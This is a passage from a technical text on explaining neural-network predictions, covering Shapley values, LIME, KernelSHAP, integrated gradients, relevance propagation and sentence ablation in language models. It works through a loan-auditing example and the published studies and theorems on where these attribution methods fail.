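where the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Income comes first in two of the six orders and adds 4 points. It adds 8 points after rent alone and 6 after postcode alone, in one order each, and 16 points in the two orders where it comes last. Its Shapley value is (2 × 4 + 8 + 6 + 2 × 16)/6 = 9 points. Rent gets 7 and postcode 4.

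Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only this formula satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(all) − v(none), here 20 points. This is completeness under another name.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes v scores zero.
- Symmetry: two features that always change v by the same amount get the same score.
- Additivity: the scores for the sum of two value functions are the sums of the separate scores.

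Additivity is the hardest axiom to defend as a requirement for explanations. Kumar and colleagues point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that without it, other formulas also satisfy the remaining axioms. One gives dummy features zero and divides the total equally among the other features, which here means 6.7 points each.

Rozenfeld (2024) notes in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* that the axioms apply to the value function v, not directly to the network. Under some replacement rules, a feature that the network ignores can still change v, so the dummy axiom does not guarantee that the feature gets zero credit.

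### LIME and KernelSHAP

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016. It has four steps:

1. Give each feature a switch. "On" keeps the applicant's value and "off" replaces it.
2. Set the switches at random many times and run the network on each altered row.
3. Give more weight to rows that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a linear regression of the output on the switches. Its coefficients are the scores.

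The switches can also control patches of an image or sentences in a prompt.

The analyst has to choose how fast a row's weight falls with distance, and this choice can change the scores a lot. Suppose each switched-off feature multiplies the weight by k. LIME then gives each conflict a score of k/(1 + k) for the lender that flags fraud if an applicant has either of two conflicts, and 1/(1 + k) for the lender that requires both. With k = 1/9, these scores are 0.1 and 0.9, which are close to the leave-one-out scores. With k = 1, they are ½ under both rules, the same as the Shapley values.

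Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017, along with an estimator called KernelSHAP that removes this choice. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) writes it as a weighted regression with a constraint. The scores φ minimise

Σ w(S) [v(S) − v(none) − Σ φᵢ]²

where the inner sum covers the features in S, and all the scores together must equal v(all) − v(none). The weight of a coalition is

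w(S) = (d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|)]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. With these weights and every coalition included, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values.

In the lending example, all six intermediate coalitions have the same weight, and the regression returns 9, 7 and 4. When only income is known, the fitted model predicts 19 per cent, while the true average is 14. It overestimates all six intermediate averages by 4 to 7 points. The Shapley values are correct, but the linear model they define approximates the network poorly when only one or two of the three features are known.

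### Cost, sampling error and grouping

An exact calculation needs v for all 2^d coalitions. For a table with 27 columns, using 100 background rows to supply replacement values, this takes about 13 billion runs of the network.

Estimators therefore rely on sampling. The simplest draws random orders of the features and averages each feature's contribution, so the error falls with the square root of the number of orders. KernelSHAP instead samples coalitions for its regression. *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (2025) compared a similar regression with exact values, for a class of models that allows exact calculation. With 10 features, the relative error was about 0.005 after 200 samples. With 50 features, it was above 9 after 200 samples, above 1 after 10,000, and near 0.05 only after 100,000. These models are not neural networks, but the number of coalitions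 grows with the number of features in the same way for both.

Newer estimators sample each coalition together with its complement, the set of all the other features. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that Shapley values depend only on the difference in v between a coalition and its complement. This also explains why the two fraud rules get the same scores. Each conflict is the other's complement, and under both rules v differs by 0 between the two conflicts and by 1 between both conflicts and none.

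According to *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025), DeepSHAP approximates marginal Shapley values from the network's gradient structure, using one backward pass per reference row instead of sampling coalitions.

An auditor can also reduce computation by scoring groups of features. Sixteen image patches have 65,536 coalitions, which take about 11 minutes to evaluate at a hundredth of a second per run. However, a group's score may differ from the sum of its members' scores. In the lender example, rent and postcode scored a total of 11 points as separate features. If the auditor merges them into one "housing" feature, housing scores 10 and income's score rises from 9 to 10.

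### The dispute over absent features

Suppose a network outputs x₁, an applicant's rent, and ignores x₂, the rent level of her district. Both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Both equal 1 for this applicant, so her output is 1, while the average output is 0.

The replacement rule affects the expected rent only when x₂ is known and x₁ is not. In that case, the expected rent stays at 0 under marginal replacement but rises to 0.9 under conditional replacement, assuming average rent rises linearly with the district's level.

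| Replacement | v(none) | v(x₁) | v(x₂) | v(both) | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Feature x₂ contributes 0.9 when it comes first and 0 when x₁ is already known, so its conditional score is the average, 0.45.

The unused feature can score higher than the one the network uses. If the features are jointly normal with correlation ρ, this happens for a fraction arcsin(ρ)/π of applicants, or 36 per cent when ρ is 0.9. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, simulated the same model with a correlation of 0.85 and found this for more than 30 per cent of points, consistent with the 32 per cent the formula gives.

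Janzing and colleagues favour marginal replacement because a feature the model does not use should score zero. Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, give a courtroom example. A model predicts reoffending from a convict's record and ignores race, but race and record are correlated. If a convict asks whether the model used his race, the score for race should be zero.

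Rozenfeld, who works at the lender Capital One, goes further and calls conditional replacement fundamentally flawed. If rent affected the district's level, adding rent first would make sense and would give scores of 1 and 0. If the district's level affected rent, adding the level first would give 0.1 and 0.9. The conditional scores of 0.55 and 0.45 are the average of the two, so in his view the method turns a correlation into causal effects in both directions. This is a good objection to reading the scores as causal effects, but it is weaker if the auditor only wants to know how much x₂ reveals about the network's output, which is not a causal question.

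Aas, Jullum and Løland, and separately Frye and co-authors, argue for conditional replacement because a model should not be judged on impossible inputs. In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) give the example of census data, where marginal replacement can combine "never married" with "husband". They trained a neural network on such data to predict whether someone earns over $50,000. The marital status column scored well above the relationship column with marginal replacement, but the two scored the same with conditional replacement because they are so closely correlated. An auditor who wants to know which column the network responds to would lose that information with the conditional scores.

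Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a developer can also exploit these impossible inputs to hide discrimination. The developer builds a classifier that discriminates by race on realistic rows and uses harmless features on unrealistic ones. Marginal replacement runs the classifier mostly on unrealistic rows, so race gets little or no credit.

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between conditional and marginal replacement a catch-22. Conditional replacement requires knowing 2^d distributions, one for each coalition. Marginal replacement makes the score depend on how the network extrapolates. For example, if one column is the product of two others, almost every marginal draw breaks that relationship.

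Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with conditional replacement, but KernelSHAP draws the absent features without regard to the known ones. Auditors therefore can't tell from the label "SHAP" alone which replacement rule was used, although KernelSHAP scores are normally marginal.

### Attempts to keep the inputs realistic

Taufiq and colleagues, two of whom had joined Janzing in arguing for marginal replacement, propose a compromise called ManifoldShap. It draws replacements as the marginal method does, discards rows that a separate classifier labels unrealistic, and averages the network's output over the rest.

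In their simulation at a correlation of 0.85, the unused feature x₂ scored highest for 4 per cent of points under ManifoldShap and for none under marginal replacement. Discarding unrealistic rows brings back some of the correlation, because most of the rows that remain when x₂ is high also have a high x₁. They then changed the model only on unrealistic inputs, so its accuracy on real data stayed the same. After this change, x₂ scored highest for more than half of the points under marginal replacement and about 10 per cent under ManifoldShap. A wider definition of "realistic" brings ManifoldShap's scores closer to the marginal ones but makes them easier to manipulate.

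They also repeated Slack and colleagues' attack on data about 6,172 criminal defendants. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most defendants, while marginal and conditional replacement more often ranked a decoy column first. The test favors ManifoldShap because the same classifier determined both where the model used race and which rows to discard. An auditor would not know where a dishonest developer had set that boundary.

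Another proposal multiplies the network's output by the density of the data, so that rare inputs contribute little. Taufiq and colleagues show that this can give credit to a feature the model ignores. If x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal features and the model is exp(x₁²/2), the density cancels the dependence on x₁, and all the credit goes to x₂.

Frye and colleagues keep conditional replacement but drop the symmetry axiom. They average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. In their census network, sex had a fairly small score under ordinary conditional replacement, but the largest score when age, sex, race and native country had to come first in the order. They attribute about 3 per cent of the network's accuracy to sex, much of it through columns such as occupation and marital status. The method is useful to an auditor who suspects indirect discrimination,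 if the assumed causal order is right.

Michiels and colleagues split each conditional score into a direct part and a part due to dependence on other features. For the network that returns x₁, the unused feature's 0.45 comes entirely from dependence, so an auditor can see that the network doesn't respond to it. However, the direct part for x₁ is only 0.55, while its marginal score is 1.

In the table, the scores are for x₁ and x₂ in that network.

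| Variant | Scores | Audit question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline at (0, 0) | 1, 0 | Why did this applicant get a different output from this reference applicant? |
| Marginal | 1, 0 | Which inputs does the network respond to, compared with typical applicants? |
| Restricted to realistic rows | Between marginal and conditional | Which inputs does it respond to on rows that could occur? |
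| Conditional | 0.55, 0.45 | How much does each feature reveal about the network's output? |
| Conditional, causes first | 1, 0 or 0.1, 0.9 | How much comes from each cause, including through its effects? |

The applicant can't tell from any of these scores what to change. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with one standard normal feature and output 2 − (x − 1)². At x = 1 the output is at its maximum of 2, and the average output is 0, so the feature scores +2. Someone who took the positive score as a reason to raise x would lower the output.

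### Two assumptions that need separate repairs

Dependent features and non-additive models cause separate problems for Shapley values, and fixing one does not fix the other. Marginal and conditional replacement agree when features are independent, but can give different Shapley values when they are not. If the model is not additive, the values do not show how features interact, because each feature gets a single number and the numbers must add up.

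Kumar and colleagues show this with a model that multiplies d independent features, each with mean zero. Because the features are independent, the replacement rule doesn't matter here. The expected output is zero until every feature is known, so the features share the credit equally and each scores f(x)/d. At (4, 1, 0.5), the output is 2 and all three features score ⅔, despite their different values. A perfect model of the features' joint distribution would give the same scores.

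The network that returns x₁ has the opposite problem. It is additive, but conditional replacement still gives the unused feature, x₂, an attribution of 0.45. Reporting interactions as well would make the explanation worse. Knowing x₁ alone raises v by 1 and knowing x₂ alone raises it by 0.9, but knowing both raises it by only 1, so the calculation produces an interaction of −0.9 in a model that has none.

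An auditor can check additivity by looking at how a feature's contribution varies across coalitions. In the lending example, income adds between 4 and 16 points depending on what is already known, a range that the single value of 9 doesn't show. Michiels and colleagues describe the related *Shapley residual*, which measures how far the contributions are from constant. With marginal replacement, a large residual indicates an interaction in the model, but with conditional replacement, it can also come from correlated features.

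### How close the estimates come to exact values

Researchers can usually check an estimator on a large network only by scoring a handful of units. Rundel and colleagues compared seven estimators with exact values on 15 tasks. Four of the tasks used deep image or language networks: a language model and a ResNet-18 with 14 units each, and two vision transformers with 16 each.

Their own estimator, ShapleyOG, chooses each new coalition based on earlier results. Its average rank over 14 of the 15 tasks was 1.3 to 1.5, depending on the number of runs. OddSHAP, introduced in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026), came next at 2.0 to 2.6. ShapleyOG needed up to about half as many runs as OddSHAP for the same accuracy. However, its average rank was 2.9 on the language model with 256 runs, and 3.1 to 3.4 on the task left out of the overall average, which had too few features for the largest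 number of runs. That number was 8,192, half of all the coalitions for 14 units, so an auditor with a task of that size could get exact values by doubling the runs.

*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) handles more features by bounding the network's output over whole groups of coalitions. Where the output is constant or linear across a group, the bounds meet and its coalitions need not be examined individually. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, the method calculated exact scores for 64 patches in 34 seconds, although there are more than 10¹⁹ coalitions. On tabular data, it gave exact values for networks with up to 2²⁵ coalitions. For one dataset with 60 features, it got within 10 per cent of the network's output in 13 seconds but could not reach 1 per cent in ten minutes. It also failed to give tight bounds on three datasets with fewer features.

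They used these exact values to test estimators on three datasets. LeverageSHAP, a variant of KernelSHAP with different sampling, was more accurate than KernelSHAP. The accuracy of TreeMSR, which first fits a tree model, varied widely across datasets. They also note that a single KernelSHAP run doesn't show how large its error is. Repeating it 100 times to measure the spread took 346 seconds on a mushroom dataset, while their exact method took 25 seconds.

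These tests leave out the case an auditor of a modern model is most likely to face, a large network with hundreds of units. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) calculates exact values by enumeration only up to 25 units. It has no exact values for CLIP, a network that matches images with text, and relies on indirect measures of faithfulness instead. Exact values are also exact only for the chosen rule for replacing absent units. OddSHAP's image and text tests use a fixed baseline, so a small error in those tests does not show that the baseline was a sensible choice.

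Different methods agree with each other much less well. Krishna and colleagues, cited by Sarpong and Commey, compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. More samples would not necessarily make the methods agree, because KernelSHAP converges on the Shapley values for its own replacement rule, while LIME converges on the coefficients for its own weights. An auditor can check whether sampling error explains a disagreement by rerunning each method with new random draws. If each method's scores barely change, sampling error is not the reason.

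## Gradients, integrated gradients and the limits of additive scores

Estimating Shapley values for a few dozen features can take thousands of runs of the network. An auditor with access to the network's weights can instead calculate a gradient, which scores every pixel of a photograph with about as much computation as a few runs.

### The gradient as a local linear model

The *gradient* is the list of the output's slopes, one for each feature. For a small change h in the features,

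f(x + h) ≈ f(x) + Σ hᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ

so the slopes are the coefficients of a linear model that matches the network near one input. Many networks are built from weighted sums and *ReLU* units, which compute ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Such a network is exactly linear within each of many small regions, and its slopes change only when the input crosses from one region to the next.

Software calculates the gradient by *backpropagation*. It runs the network once and stores every unit's result, then works backwards from the output, multiplying slopes layer by layer. It calculates each unit's slope once and reuses it to calculate the slopes in earlier layers, so the backward pass takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs, whether the input is a table row with 27 columns or a photograph with 50,176 pixels. Leave-one-out would need 50,177 runs for that photograph.

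Text is made of discrete tokens, so a model's output has no gradient with respect to a token itself. Attribution software instead differentiates with respect to the token's *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network, and then combines the results into one score per token.

### Flat and noisy gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-feature example of saturation:

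f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. A lender's network might treat years of credit history this way if extra years stop helping after a certain point. At x = 2 the slope is 0, even though x accounts for the output's entire increase of 1 from the baseline x = 0.

Multiplying each slope by the feature's value gives scores that add up to the output if the model is a ReLU network without *biases*, the constants that units add to their weighted sums. Gupta and Arora (2019) prove this in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*. Doubling the input of such a network doubles its output, and in general f(λx) = λf(x) for λ > 0. Differentiating with respect to λ at λ = 1 gives Σ xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ = f(x). The saturating function has biases, so the proof does not cover it, and its score at x = 2 is 0 instead of 1. For VGG-19, an image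 classifier with biases, Gupta and Arora found that the sum of the scores still rose roughly in line with the output, but they show this for only one image.

Gradients can also be noisy. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, fed 256 evenly spaced numbers between −2 and 2 into untrained ReLU networks with 200 units per layer. The gradient changed gradually from one input to the next in a network with one hidden layer, but looked like white noise in a network with 24.

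"The Shattered Gradients Problem" proves that the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is 1/2ᴸ for a plain network with L layers. The gradient is a sum over all paths through the network on which every unit is active. A unit active for one input has an even chance of being active for the other, so the share of paths the two inputs have in common halves with each layer. With 24 layers, the correlation is about one in 17 million.

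Networks with *skip connections*, which add a layer's input to its output, are much less affected. With suitable rescaling, the correlation falls roughly as 1/√L, and the theory predicts about 0.7 for a network with 100 layers. These results assume random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the noise. An auditor can check a trained network by changing the input very slightly and recalculating the gradient. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input, which gives steadier scores but describes a neighbourhood instead of a single point.

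### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy for saturation is to average the slopes along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

For the saturating function, with baseline 0 and input 2, the point at α is 2α. The slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the full rise in output.

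Completeness holds in general because integrating the slopes along a path gives the total change in output. The software replaces the integral with an average over 20 to 300 points. With 20 points at α = 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1, nine of the slopes are 1 and the rest are 0 (taking the slope at the bend as 0), so the score is 0.9 instead of 1. An auditor can detect this kind of error in any network by comparing the sum of the scores with the change in output, but a correct total does not show that the method has divided the credit sensibly among the features.

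The slope must also exist along almost all of the path. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) note in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the original paper's condition was too weak. Suppose the output is the larger of x₁ and x₂, and the path runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The two features are equal along the whole path, so neither slope exists anywhere on it. The software then uses whatever slopes its programmers chose for ties, so two programs can divide the credit differently.

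### The choice of baseline and path

In the same saturating example, the score of x is 1 with a baseline of 0, ½ with a baseline of 0.5, and 0 with a baseline of 1 or more. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output is close to zero, such as a black image or, for text, an embedding of all zeros. Because the formula multiplies by the difference from the baseline, a black baseline gives every fully black pixel a score of zero, even if the network recognises a black cat by its colour. Averaging over many baselines avoids relying on a single arbitrary one, but the score then compares the input with the whole group.

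The path also affects the scores. Suppose a lender offers the smaller of two limits, and an applicant's limits are £10,000 based on income and £30,000 based on property. The baseline is zero for both. Along the straight line from the baseline, the income limit is always the smaller one, so integrated gradients attributes the full £10,000 to it. The Shapley calculation raises one limit at a time. Raising the first has no effect because the other is still zero, and raising the second increases the offer to £10,000. Averaged over both orders, each limit scores £5,000. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same function and call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result. The integrated gradients result matches what would happen if either limit rose a little, while the Shapley result reflects the fact that the applicant needed both.

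They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind with certain desirable properties. Other researchers found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four corrected versions. Since Shapley values are also unique under their own axioms, uniqueness doesn't help an auditor decide between £10,000 and £5,000.

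Points on the path can also be unlike anything in the training data. For example, the midpoint between a word's embedding and zero usually isn't the embedding of any word. This is less of a problem for photographs with a black image as the baseline, because the midpoint is a dim photograph.

### Relevance propagation

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, distributes the output backwards through the network according to fixed rules. In a layer of weighted sums, each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a unit has a relevance of 8 and its inputs contributed 6 and 2, they receive 6 and 2. If it has a relevance of 1 and its inputs contributed 5 and −4.9, they receive 50 and −49, because the contributions nearly cancel. The common ε-rule limits this by adding a small constant to the denominator,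 which is the sum of the contributions. Apart from that correction, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

The scores can depend on how the programmer wrote the network. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the product x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. A common rule for multiplication gives each factor half the relevance. If the network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, the scores are 6, 6 and 12. If it computes x₁(x₂x₃), they are 12, 6 and 6. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives 8 each in both cases.

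This matters for *transformers*, the networks behind most language models, because they multiply many of their internal values. Their *attention* layers calculate a weight for each token and use the weights to average the tokens' value vectors. The variant AttnLRP passes relevance back through both the weights and the values, while CP-LRP treats the weights as constants and passes relevance back only through the values. You et al. compared the two on BERT, an early transformer, using short film-review sentences (SST) and full reviews (IMDB). They correlated each method's scores with leave-one-out scores. They also removed tokens in two orders, least relevant first and most relevant first, and measured how much higher the output stayed with the first order.

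| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Removal gap, SST | Removal gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

Both versions of LRP did much better than integrated gradients on both measures. The correlations are harder to interpret, because leave-one-out did worse than LRP in the removal test on full reviews. A long review often repeats its verdict, so removing one word barely changes the model's output. A method that gives credit to the repeated words will therefore justifiably disagree with leave-one-out.

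Other studies also favour LRP on transformers. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) compares methods by masking genes in order of their scores, and ranks LRP first on every network tested. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for scoring neurons inside the language model Llama 3.1 8B, a method related to LRP with one backward pass beat integrated gradients with ten in almost every setting.

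An auditor who uses LRP has to report the exact rules. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions for transformers left out the feed-forward blocks, which sit between the attention layers. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) proves that when a network adds position information to the token embeddings, the scores no longer add up to the output if the auditor ignores the relevance of the positions. *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that two older backpropagation rules, deconvolution and guided backpropagation, merely recover the input image. Tests with randomised weights can expose this fault.

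### Three functions with the same score

Completeness fixes the sum of the scores, but an auditor can't infer from it how the output would respond to a small change in a feature. The functions in the table all rise by 1 between the baseline of 0 and the input of 2.

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Output at 2.2 | Slope at 2 | Integrated gradients and Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
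| x/2 | 0 | 1 | 1.1 | ½ | 1 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5x − 2 ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | −½ | 1 |

When a function has only one feature, a complete method must attribute the whole difference, f(2) − f(0) = 1, to that feature. An applicant who saw a score of +1 and raised x would increase the output of the first function, leave the output of the second unchanged and lower the output of the third.

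Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

- It is complete. The reference prediction may be the average output over a *baseline distribution* instead of the output at a single baseline.
- It is *linear*: if the model is a sum of separate one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

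Integrated gradients has both properties, under the condition on slopes, and so do Shapley values with marginal replacement. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME do not.

The user wants to know which of two behaviours the model has when feature j moves by up to δ from its present value, for example whether the output rises or falls. The user sees the scores and applies any decision rule, which may involve chance. *Specificity* is the lowest probability of a correct answer among all models with the first behaviour, and *sensitivity* is the lowest among all models with the second. The theorem states that

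specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ and always answering "rises" gives 1 + 0. Both total 1, so no way of using the scores can guarantee a higher total than guessing.

The theorem assumes that the baseline distribution includes some values of the feature that are more than δ from its present value. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, a condition that ReLU networks of moderate size meet.

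The proof extends the one-feature example. For a model that depends on one feature, completeness sets the score to f(x) minus the average output over the baseline. Changing the function far from x changes that average without changing the behaviour near x, so a model with any given behaviour near x can be built to have any score. In particular, a model that rises near x and one that falls can both have a score of 0, and the user's rule must then treat them alike. If the rule outputs "rises" with probability r, it is right with probability r for the first model and 1 − r for the second. Specificity and sensitivity cannot exceed these two probabilities, so their sum is at most 1. Linearity extends the argument to models that add up several one-feature functions.

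### What the theorem covers

The theorem concerns whether the output would change if the feature changed. If the question is instead how the output came to differ from the baseline, a score of 1 correctly describes all three functions in the table. Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to *recourse*, where an applicant needs to know whether to raise or lower a feature, and to finding *spurious features*, such as a watermark on an X-ray that should not affect the diagnosis. The theorem shows that two popular requirements do not help with these tasks. Sarpong and Commey misdescribe it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

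The paper also claims that the gradient can always distinguish a nearly flat function from a steeper one if the change in input is small enough. This holds for any given function, but how small the change must be depends on the function. A network can be flat over a tiny step and steep just beyond it, so no single distance works for every network in a rich class, although the formal statement implies that one does.

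The guarantee is for the worst case, since a single pair of models is enough to defeat a decision rule. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also consider the average case over simple models. One example is f(x) = ax² − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution and a baseline distribution with mean 0 and mean square 0.6. The slope is 2a − 1 and the score is 0.4a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens 30 per cent of the time. They prove that the error rate is at least 25 per cent for a family of such polynomials, though these are not trained networks.

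### Trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues accept that training may rule out most of the awkward cases in their theory. For example, a network that has learned from millions of loans is unlikely to have a peak in its income curve at just the height that hides a falling slope. They therefore tested trained networks on five small tabular datasets, including one of credit approvals, and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten networks with different random seeds and scored 20 test examples.

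They then changed one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range. For recourse, they checked whether the output was larger when a high-scoring feature rose than when it fell. For spurious features, they checked whether the features with scores far from zero were the ones that moved the output most. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. On the tabular data, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On the images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method was close to guessing.

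The recourse test is unnecessarily hard on additive scores because it uses the score to predict the direction of change. Even a linear model's scores can fail such a test. In the linear model of loan losses, income and rent each contributed +2 to one applicant's prediction, but raising her income would lower the prediction. Dividing each score by the feature's difference from the baseline (−1 for income and 2 for rent) gives the correct slopes, −2 and 1. This may be why integrated gradients generally did better in the experiments when the baseline was each feature's minimum rather than its mean, since no value is below the minimum.

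The theorem covers every decision rule, including those that apply such corrections. The lack of a correction also cannot explain the poor results of integrated gradients on images, because the baseline was black and no pixel could be darker. However, a single pixel has very little effect on the output, and an auditor would rarely ask about one. The experiments show that reading the sign of a score as advice is unreliable in ordinary small networks. They do not establish how well corrected scores for larger units would work in large networks.

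### Querying the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define the task precisely and then run the network on the relevant inputs. For the three functions in the table, comparing the outputs at 1.8 and 2.2 is enough to tell them apart. An auditor who wants to know whether a 10 per cent rise in income would lower an applicant's predicted risk can make that change and run the network again.

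The number of queries needed depends on how quickly the output can change. Suppose the output changes by at most one unit per unit change in the feature, and the auditor wants to know whether raising the feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by at least 0.01. Four evenly spaced queries are enough to detect this. For ten features that change together, such as the pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 random queries would detect such an effect with more than 90 per cent probability. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, and an auditor rarely knows the maximum rate of change for a real network. With thousands of features, the auditor can still use gradients or integrated gradients to choose which ones to query, but should also include some with scores near zero, because saturation or an unsuitable baseline can give an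 important feature a low score.

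## Ablating parts of a prompt in a language model

Suppose the lender also uses a language model that reads an applicant's 40-sentence file, including a letter from her landlord, and writes, "She missed two rent payments. We should decline the loan." To find out which sentences led to this response, an auditor can delete some of them and run the model again. The loan network returned one number, but a language model writes many tokens, so the auditor must first decide what to measure.

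### What to fix before scoring

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, lists five choices that give a set of scores its meaning:

- the quantity being explained, such as a token's probability
- what stays fixed while the rest changes
- the output, which can be one token, a statement or the whole response
- the process that generates the output
- the features that can receive credit

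The last choice matters because each token the model writes becomes an input for the next one. In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The French words "Le chien est" help the model predict that an adjective comes next, while the English word "black" determines which one. An auditor who wants to know how the prompt shaped the translation should therefore hold the French words fixed and score only the English ones.

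Nguyen measured the effect of this choice by applying integrated gradients to the language model OLMoE as it answered 120 factual questions. When every token could receive credit, the model's own earlier tokens got 29 per cent of the total, the question got 25 per cent, and most of the rest went to formatting tokens. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding from such scores that the prompt hardly mattered. Holding the generated tokens fixed also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.63. Even replacing a token's probability with its logarithm reordered the prompt tokens, with a correlation of 0.47.

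The auditor must also decide whether to hold the response constant or generate a new one. Suppose the model gives its original response a probability of 0.30 with the full file and 0.01 without the landlord's letter. The wording depended on the letter. But if the auditor generates new responses without the letter, they may all still recommend declining the loan because of the applicant's low income, in which case the decision did not depend on the letter. Most of the methods below hold the response constant, because a single run can then score it and the auditor doesn't have to compare different texts.

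Nguyen also tested whether completeness reliably indicates *faithfulness*, meaning how well scores predict what the model does when its inputs change. OLMoE is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks. As integrated gradients moves from the baseline to the real input, the router can switch networks and cause a jump in the output, which the slopes do not capture. With 200 steps, the median gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output was 47 per cent of that change. Freezing the router's choices reduced the median gap to 17 per cent.

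The rankings were still useful, since deleting tokens in order of their scores beat deleting them in random order for 91 per cent of the output tokens. The size of the completeness gap correlated only weakly with this advantage (−0.26, and −0.22 in a test that added tokens instead). An auditor should therefore not accept or reject scores on completeness alone. However, beating a random order is a weak test, and these results come from one attribution method and answers of at most 16 tokens.

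### Leave-one-out over sentences

For a response R, a question Q and a context C, the leave-one-out score of sentence i is

sᵢ = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without sentence i)

The letter scores log(0.30/0.01) = 3.4. The model already has the text of R, so it can calculate the probability of every token in a single run. Scoring the file takes 41 runs, one for the full file and one for each deletion. Longer contexts require more computation. *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) used a set of Wikipedia articles that averaged 166 sentences, the longest having 872.

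Suppose the file also contains a bank statement that records the missed payments. Deleting either record alone might lower the probability only from 0.30 to 0.29, for a score of 0.03, while deleting both lowers it to 0.01. This is the "or" rule again, so leave-one-out misses both records. This is likely common in practice, because documents retrieved by a search often repeat each other. As with rent and postcode, the auditor can treat passages as one unit when they state the same fact.

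Another innocent explanation for a low score is that the model learned the fact in training. It may then write the same response even when the sentence stating that fact is removed from the prompt. In that case, the sentence supports the response but did not cause it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call the search for supporting text *corroborative* attribution and the search for causes *contributive*.

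Deletion can also change the meaning of the text that remains. If a file reads "Her brother co-signed the lease. He lost his job in May", deleting the first sentence may make "he" refer to the landlord. And a text with gaps may be unlike the model's training data, which could make the test invalid.

### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit a linear surrogate as LIME does, with sentences as the features, but give every random subset the same weight. Each subset includes each sentence of the context with probability ½. The auditor runs the model on the shortened context, records the probability p that the model gives to the original response, and converts p to its *logit*, log(p/(1 − p)). The auditor then fits a lasso, typically to 32 such runs, to predict the logit from which sentences were present, and uses the lasso's coefficients as the sentences' scores.

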